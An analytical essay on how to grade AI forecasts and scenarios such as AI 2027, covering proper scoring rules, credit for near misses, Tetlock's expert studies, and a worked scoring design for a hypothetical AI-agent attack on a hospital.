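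AI Futures Project also reported errors that a different pace of events would not explain. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power. The graders saw no sign that this had happened. They said their biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, as measured by one survey, though they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey.

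In November the timing error changed direction. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level that AI 2027 does not reach until five months later.

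The scenario had seemed much too fast on one measure, but it was now too slow on a closely related one. All the forecasters who contributed to the update now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

This concerns only one measure at one company, so it is not a new grade for the whole scenario. The range of plausible values is wide. METR also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

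The estimate does provide a good test of the forecasters' probabilities. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. A story has no probabilities to score this way. In this case, though, the story they had come to think was too fast was closer to the truth than the model they built later.

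Others also expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten forecasts for the year five months early because events already seemed to have overtaken some of them. One forecast, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, was harder to judge than the forecaster had assumed.

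### Other AI scorecards

Longer records show how often a prediction is roughly right but fails on a detail. The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partly right predictions get half credit.

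How partial successes are counted matters much more for the latest batch, from 2025. With two hits, five partial successes and three misses, the score is 20% if partial successes count as zero and 45% if they count as half. The report's editors, who grade their own predictions, give partial credit for predicting the right event but the wrong size, the right trend but the wrong company, or a threshold that was nearly reached. They advise readers to be suspicious of the partial successes.

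A prediction that comes true late earns no such credit, although the editors say their misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls. They defend the strict deadline because they think a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can be wrong about timing. They also point out that someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would score well without saying anything useful.

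*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay from June 2024, predicted human-level AI by 2027, enormous investment in computing and a US government takeover of the effort. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction it rates as wrong is that openly available models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting advantage. The scorecard puts the best Chinese models three to six months behind the leading US ones.

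That verdict depends on how one reads the essay. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would remain proprietary, the prediction still holds. The scorecard uses the broader reading because the essay's policy advice relies on it. It also states in advance that the verdict will be reopened if the gap grows beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

*How did Leopold do* (2026) called revenue from AI the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, especially with months to go. Neither description gives the error in timing, which may be small. When a quantity grows quickly, a forecast can be far off in size but close in time. If revenue grows tenfold a year, as the AI Futures Project says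 Anthropic's had, $60 billion becomes $100 billion in less than three months. If it grows threefold a year, that takes between five and six months.

Political predictions tend to fail more often than technological ones. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counts eight predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essay as confirmed, and eight about politics and the economy as false. Dubach concludes that a single dated story works well for regular trends such as computing power and poorly for elections or changes of leadership. The State of AI Report shows a similar pattern, with scores of 38% on geopolitics and 75% on industry, although it graded only four geopolitical predictions. AI 2027's mistake about China also fits the pattern, but the conflicts it predicted between government and AI companies do not, because they happened earlier than it forecast.

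### The case for and against detailed scenarios

AI 2027 tells a detailed story because its team found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Dates and numbers let other people show that a forecast was wrong, and the gradings above would have been impossible without them. The AI Futures Project also uses the scenario to update its forecasts. Its forecasters later check whether events are following the same general path. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and shift their later dates accordingly.

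Detail also helps with planning. The warning that "AI could cause a disaster" gives a government little to prepare for. A story in which a company keeps a powerful hacking model to itself lets officials ask who would know about the model and who could inspect it. These questions remain useful even if the model arrives a year late or belongs to a different company.

But detail also makes a scenario more persuasive than it should be, and if the scenario turns out wrong, its writers can say it was never meant to be exact. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a long tail of possible late dates pulls the median past the most likely year.

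At the scenario's launch, *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten article by one of its writers, already suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. On that reading, events had only about a 20% chance of moving that fast, so the writers themselves should have expected a delay. A reader who learns only the dates can't know this, and a grader who treats them as a median forecast is testing a claim the writers didn't make.

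The solution is to score the forecasters' stated probabilities as well as the story. In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030. With a ranked score for dates, we can compare those forecasts directly, whatever either forecaster wrote in a scenario.

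Even careful scorecards cover only part of a scenario. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* notes that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which shifts attention toward numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more. The vaguest parts of a scenario can then go ungraded, so all the recorded misses come from the specific parts.

### When a warning is worth acting on

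A scenario doesn't have to be likely to deserve a response. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the harm occurs, and the harm has probability *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens, while doing without it costs an average of *pL* in avoidable losses. The precaution is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/*L*

If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in damage, it is worth taking when the threat has more than a 2% chance of occurring. A warning with a 5% chance of coming true is therefore worth acting on. Over 100 such warnings, the precautions would cost $100 million and prevent about $250 million in damage, but someone who scored the warnings only by whether they came true would count about 95 failures.

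The threshold differs between users. If the same precaution cost another organization $5 million, its threshold would be 10%, and it should not act on the 5% forecast. Forecasters who report a probability instead of just issuing a warning let each user decide whether to act.

A planner deciding whether to take a precaution needs the probability of all the harm it would prevent, which may be much higher than the probability of the exact scenario. Suppose a ten-step scenario has a 1% chance of happening exactly as written, but the chance of some similar attack is 8%. The probability is below the 2% threshold for a defense that works only against the exact scenario, but above it for one that works against similar attacks too. How much tolerance a planner should have for near misses therefore depends on what the precaution covers.

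Timing also changes the calculation. If the precaution costs $1 million a year and events move at 65% of the pace in a 12-month forecast, the total cost rises to $1.54 million and the threshold for acting rises to 3.1%, so the 5% warning is still worth acting on. A harm that comes earlier than forecast can cost far more, because the precaution may not be ready in time to prevent the full $50 million loss. A score that treats early and late errors alike would not reflect this difference.

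### Judging forecasters only after disasters

People usually examine warnings after a disaster, which favors forecasters who always warn. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance each year. One forecaster says 10% every year and another says 100%. In the years with a disaster, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 and the alarmist's is a perfect 0. Over all years, the honest forecaster averages 0.09 and the alarmist 0.90.

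*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and demonstrated it in a simulation. The simulated outcomes average zero with a variance of 1, and one-third of that variance is predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicts zero. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

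| Forecaster | MSE, all cases | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best when only the highest outcomes are graded. Those outcomes average about 2.1. Only a third of the variance is predictable, so the perfect forecast for them averages about 0.7. The extremist's forecasts average 3.2, which is slightly closer to 2.1. The perfect forecaster looks too cautious because the grader has selected cases in which the unpredictable part happened to be large. When events are highly predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best even on extreme outcomes.

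Asking for probabilities doesn't solve this. In the same simulation, the extremist's probability forecasts also had the best CRPS on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues explain that weighting a proper score toward some outcomes makes it improper, because forecasters then score best by exaggerating the chances of those outcomes.

A grader who cares most about disasters can instead give extra weight to questions about high thresholds, such as "Will the damage exceed $1 billion?", and score them whether or not a disaster follows. This version of the CRPS is still proper. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster came first again under it, with a score of 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575.

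After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter. Prosecutors had accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Alarmists face no comparable risk. Tichy (2023) observes in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* that nobody notices a forecast of a financial crisis while the economy does well, but the same forecast brings interviews and book sales if the crisis comes.

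Tichy's remedy is to check calibration, which means grouping cases by what forecasters said instead of by what happened. For threat scenarios, this requires listing every warning before anyone knows which will look accurate, and keeping those that come to nothing on the list.

The same selection affects scenario writers' reputations. Astral Codex Ten praises "What 2026 Looks Like", an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The success is impressive, but less so if many people wrote similar scenarios at the time and were wrong. AI 2027 is better evidence in this respect, because its writers drew attention to it at publication and have graded it both when it was doing well and when it was doing badly.

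Reviewing warnings only after quiet years creates the opposite bias, because a forecaster who never warns will look perfect. Some years are also quiet because people acted on the warnings. The AI Futures Project now states its forecasts on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not count against the forecasts. That condition is reasonable for a warning meant to change policy, but it can also excuse a wrong forecast unless the forecasters say beforehand how large a slowdown would have to be to count.

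## Can credit for near misses be given to AI forecasts without excusing errors?

The best precedent is a study of political and economic forecasts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting predictions from people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003, 284 experts had given 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election, and the experts gave a probability for each. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), where he also tested how giving partial credit for wrong forecasts affected the rankings.

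### "I was almost right"

Experts whose forecasts failed often said that they had nearly been right. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defenses they used, including that the outcome had been a close call and that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock gives similar examples from experts on the Iraq War, including "It almost went my way" and "I'll be proved right later".

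Some of these excuses may have been true. But if a coup narrowly fails, the expert who predicted it was almost right and the expert who ruled it out was almost wrong. Tetlock found that experts accepted only the judgment that suited them, and he subtitled a 1998 paper on these defenses "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts commonly called their own failures near misses, but almost none made the same allowance for others.

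The excuses were also associated with a failure to learn. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. He compared how much they changed their minds with how much the rules of probability required. Hedgehogs made 19% of the required change when they were wrong and 80% when they were right. Foxes made 59% when they were wrong and 60% when they were right. Suppose one success should raise an expert's confidence in a theory by 10 points and one failure should lower it by 10. After one of each, a hedgehog's confidence has risen by about 6 points, while a fox's has barely changed.

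### What partial credit did to the rankings

Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, and Tetlock checked whether more generous scoring would change that. LeCompte reports that partial credit for claimed near misses narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments closed it. Neither extra credit for bold predictions that came true nor adjustments for question difficulty closed the gap.

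A made-up example shows why the credit has to be so large. Suppose hedgehogs are wrong on 40 forecasts out of 100 and foxes on 30. If both groups call half of their errors near misses, even full credit leaves hedgehogs with 20 errors and foxes with 15. If hedgehogs call 60% of their errors near misses and foxes 40%, the gap between the groups closes only when each claimed near miss earns 83% of the credit for a correct forecast.

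Near misses also probably don't explain the experts' overconfidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. A grader would have to count about two-thirds of the failures as successes to raise that figure to 90%.

Another weakness of the timing defense is that forecasters can keep using it no matter how much time passes. Some hedgehogs argued that the study was too short for the trends they saw to play out. Collins points out that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run.

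Partial credit after the event also changes what a probability means. Suppose a grader scores a coup that nearly succeeds as 0.3 instead of 0. An expert who sees a 20% chance of a successful coup and a 30% chance of a near miss should then report 29% (0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30). Anyone who reads the 29% as the chance of a successful coup will be misled. A better approach is to ask in advance both whether anyone will attempt a coup and whether a coup will succeed. The expert can then answer 50% and 20%, and gets credit on the first question if an attempt fails.

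### What is the distance between two events?

Meteorologists can measure in kilometers how far a storm was from its forecast position. They have also seen enough storms to know how large a typical displacement is. Neighborhood scores such as the FSS apply the same window to the forecast and the observations, so nobody has to decide case by case whether a miss was close.

Dates and amounts have a natural distance too, but scores for different quantities are harder to combine. The CRPS is in the units of the quantity forecast, so a grader can't add an error of two months to an error of $2 billion. Nane and Cooke (2024) introduce a version that doesn't depend on the units in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*.

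When a scenario has several dated milestones, a grader can also score the gaps between them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* describes a suitable tool, the *variogram score*, which compares the expected difference between each pair of values with the observed difference. Suppose three milestones arrive in months 5, 8 and 14. One scenario put them in months 3, 6 and 12, and another in months 4, 9 and 13.

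| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Total error in dates | 6 months | 3 months |
| Squared error in gaps | 0 | 8 |

The second scenario's dates are more accurate, but the first spaces the milestones correctly and is two months early throughout. The variogram score can't detect an error that is the same for every value. In weather forecasting that is a limitation, but here it separates the shared delay from other errors, as long as the grader also reports the delay. This approach works only if all the milestones eventually happen.

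Political and technical events have no such scale. If a forecast predicted a cyberattack on a hospital, people could disagree about whether an attack on an ambulance service or one on a different hospital's supplier was the nearer miss. A health ministry might group events by the patients affected, while a software company might group them by the flaw that the attackers used. Someone has to choose how to group them, and that choice depends on who will use the forecast.

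Comparing the wording of two predictions is a poor way to measure how close they are. "The regulator approves the merger" and "The regulator blocks the merger" differ by one word but describe opposite outcomes. "The regulator blocks the merger" and "The deal collapses over antitrust objections" share few words but could describe the same event. A language model could compare the meanings instead, but the judge that Chandak and colleagues used only had to decide whether two answers were the same, which is easier than deciding how far apart they are. The high agreement between judges on that question therefore doesn't show that they would agree on how close two answers are.

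If a model rates closeness, it should rate the possible outcomes against each other before any of them happens. People can then check the ratings, and nobody can adjust them to suit a particular forecaster.

### Rules for fair credit

The first rule is to fix the margin before the outcome is known, so that nobody can widen it afterwards to turn a miss into a hit. The grader should also be someone other than the forecaster. LeCompte reports that all of Tetlock's experts held evidence for their views to a lower standard than evidence against them.

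The margin used to credit near misses should also be used to count false alarms. Suppose an event happens once in a year, and a forecaster issues warnings for February, May, August and November. With a margin of one month either side, the warnings cover the whole year. If the grader checks only whether the event had a warning, the forecaster gets a perfect score without knowing anything about when the event would happen. Checking each warning against the same margin shows that three of the four were false alarms.

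Applying the tolerance to missed events but not to false alarms is also unfair to a good forecaster. If the only warning was for July and the event came in August, a grader might count the event as predicted but still count the July warning as a false alarm, which leaves half of the double penalty in place. Each event should excuse only one warning. Otherwise, a forecaster could issue several warnings around the same date and get credit for all of them.

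A wider margin makes success easier for everyone, including people who are guessing, so the grader has to score a baseline by the same rule. Suppose an event is sure to happen in one of the next 24 months, each equally likely. A month named at random is right 4% of the time, or 12% with a margin of one month either side. Always naming month 12 does slightly better with that margin, because the whole margin falls within the 24 months. The table compares these guesses with a hypothetical forecaster. Skill is the forecaster's improvement over the month-12 guess, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

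| Margin either side | Random month | Always month 12 | Forecaster | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 month | 12% | 13% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 months | 27% | 29% | 45% | 22% |
| 6 months | 47% | 54% | 60% | 13% |

The forecaster's success rate is highest with the widest margin, but anyone could achieve most of that success by naming month 12. The forecaster's strength is in getting within one to three months. Results should cover several margins, because the first row alone makes the forecaster look almost useless, while the success rate in the last row alone makes it look better than the evidence supports.

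Chance is also too easy a baseline in many fields. Tetlock's experts barely beat a "chimp" that gave each of the three outcomes an equal probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions made the chimp look better by excluding absurd answers, such as growth of a million percent. The choice of possible answers therefore partly determines how well a guesser does. A grader of AI forecasts could include a baseline that assumes recent trends will continue, and score it with the same margins as the forecasts.

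### A worked design for a threat forecast

Suppose analysts warn that an AI agent will shut down a hospital with a cyberattack in the second half of the coming year. The plain way to score this is a single question: "Will an AI agent shut down a hospital by the end of month 12?" A more informative design asks what has happened by the end of months 6, 12, 18 and 24, at three levels of detail:

| Level | Possible answers at each deadline |
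|---|---|
| Any attack | Attack; none yet |
| Sector | Health care; utilities; none yet |
| Target | Hospital; ambulance dispatch; electricity; water; none yet |

Under rules set in advance, an attack qualifies only if an AI agent carries it out and the service stops for at least 24 hours, and only the first such attack on one of the four targets counts. Forecasters give a probability to every answer at every deadline. Each of the 12 combinations of level and deadline gets a multi-category Brier score from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The sum of these scores is proper because each score is proper.

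Five hypothetical forecasts concern the timing and target of a possible attack. The storyteller is certain that a hospital will be attacked between months 7 and 12, and the skeptic is certain that there will be no attack. The analyst puts the chance of an attack by each of the four deadlines at 10%, 30%, 50% and 60%. If an attack happens, the analyst gives a 40% chance that the target is a hospital, 30% ambulance dispatch, 20% electricity and 10% water. The generalist and the baseline both treat the four targets as equally likely. The generalist agrees with the analyst about the timing, while the baseline puts the chance of an attack by each deadline at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

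In the event, an AI agent shuts down an ambulance dispatch system between months 13 and 18. The scores are:

| Forecast | Plain question | Any attack | Sector | Target | Total for the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Skeptic | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Analyst | 0.014 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Generalist | 0.006 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
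| Baseline | 0.003 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 6.8 |

On the plain question, the skeptic has a perfect score and the storyteller has the worst possible one. The full design ranks the storyteller above the skeptic, but both do far worse than the three forecasts that expressed uncertainty. The analyst's score is about 40% better than the baseline's at the two broader levels and about 20% better on the exact target, which suggests that the analyst knew more about the timing and the sector than about the victim.

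The analyst also beats the generalist, even though the target the analyst thought most likely was the wrong one, because the analyst gave extra probability to health care. If the attack had hit the water supply instead, the generalist would have scored better, so detail helps only forecasters who have some knowledge to support it.

The credit for a near miss has limits. Here is how the storyteller and the skeptic would score in other cases:

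| What happens | Storyteller | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack, months 7–12 | 0 | 18 |
| Hospital attack, months 13–18 | 6 | 12 |
| Ambulance attack, months 13–18 | 10 | 12 |
| Electricity attack, months 13–18 | 14 | 12 |
| No attack within 24 months | 18 | 0 |

If the storyteller gets both the date and the sector wrong, it scores worse than the skeptic. A false alarm gets no credit if nothing happens. Whether the boundary is in the right place depends on the groups and deadlines, and a different user might choose others. An electricity company, for example, would want more detail about utilities and less about hospitals. Publishing the three levels separately lets readers apply their own weights.

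Asking the same question with several deadlines also shows whether forecasters account for the length of time covered. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, notes that ordinary forecasters give roughly the same probability whether a question covers the next 6 months or the next 12, while better ones adjust. Someone who answers 20% to both implies that the event can't first happen in the last 6 months. If the monthly risk is constant, a 20% chance over 6 months becomes 36% over 12.

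But asking about so many outcomes can distort the forecasts. In one of Tetlock's exercises, experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1.0, as they should. When the experts then considered many detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09. When the foxes then had to adjust their figures to add up to 1, they did not return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

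One precaution is to ask forecasters for the probability of any attack first, then have them divide that fixed total among the sectors and targets, so that it can't grow as the list of details gets longer. Forecasters may still divide it badly, for example by giving too large a share to vivid details.

### Do clear probabilities make this unnecessary?

Forecasters who are unsure whether an attack will come in July or August can divide their probability between the two months, so those who put all of it on July deserve the penalty for overconfidence. On this view, credit for near misses is unnecessary and only encourages the excuses that Tetlock recorded.

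The objection is right that near-miss credit isn't needed to make forecasters honest, since the Brier score on the plain question already rewards honesty. That is also why the design above gives the storyteller the full penalty for every false statement about the target, and credit only for broader statements that were true.

But a score also has to show who forecasts well. Nane and Cooke likewise distinguish rewarding quality from rewarding honesty. Narrow questions about rare events are a slow way to identify the better forecaster. Suppose an exact scenario has a 3% chance, and one forecaster says 3% while a rival says 1%. It would take about 1,160 independent questions of this kind before the better forecaster's average lead was expected to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If a broader event has a 30% chance and the two forecasters say 30% and 10%,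 it would take about 84 questions.

Many forecasts also come without probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, observe that scholars, officials and pundits often leave their uncertainty vague when they debate foreign policy, arguing that clearer estimates would only add arbitrary detail. A grader who has only a dated story can still compare it with events at several levels and margins. That would show how close the story came, but not how confident its writers should have been.

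All 12 scores in the worked design depend on a single attack, so a forecaster who happened to be right about it would score well on most of them. Adding more questions about the same attack would not separate skill from luck. Organizers would need to run the same design on many separate threats, including those that never materialize.
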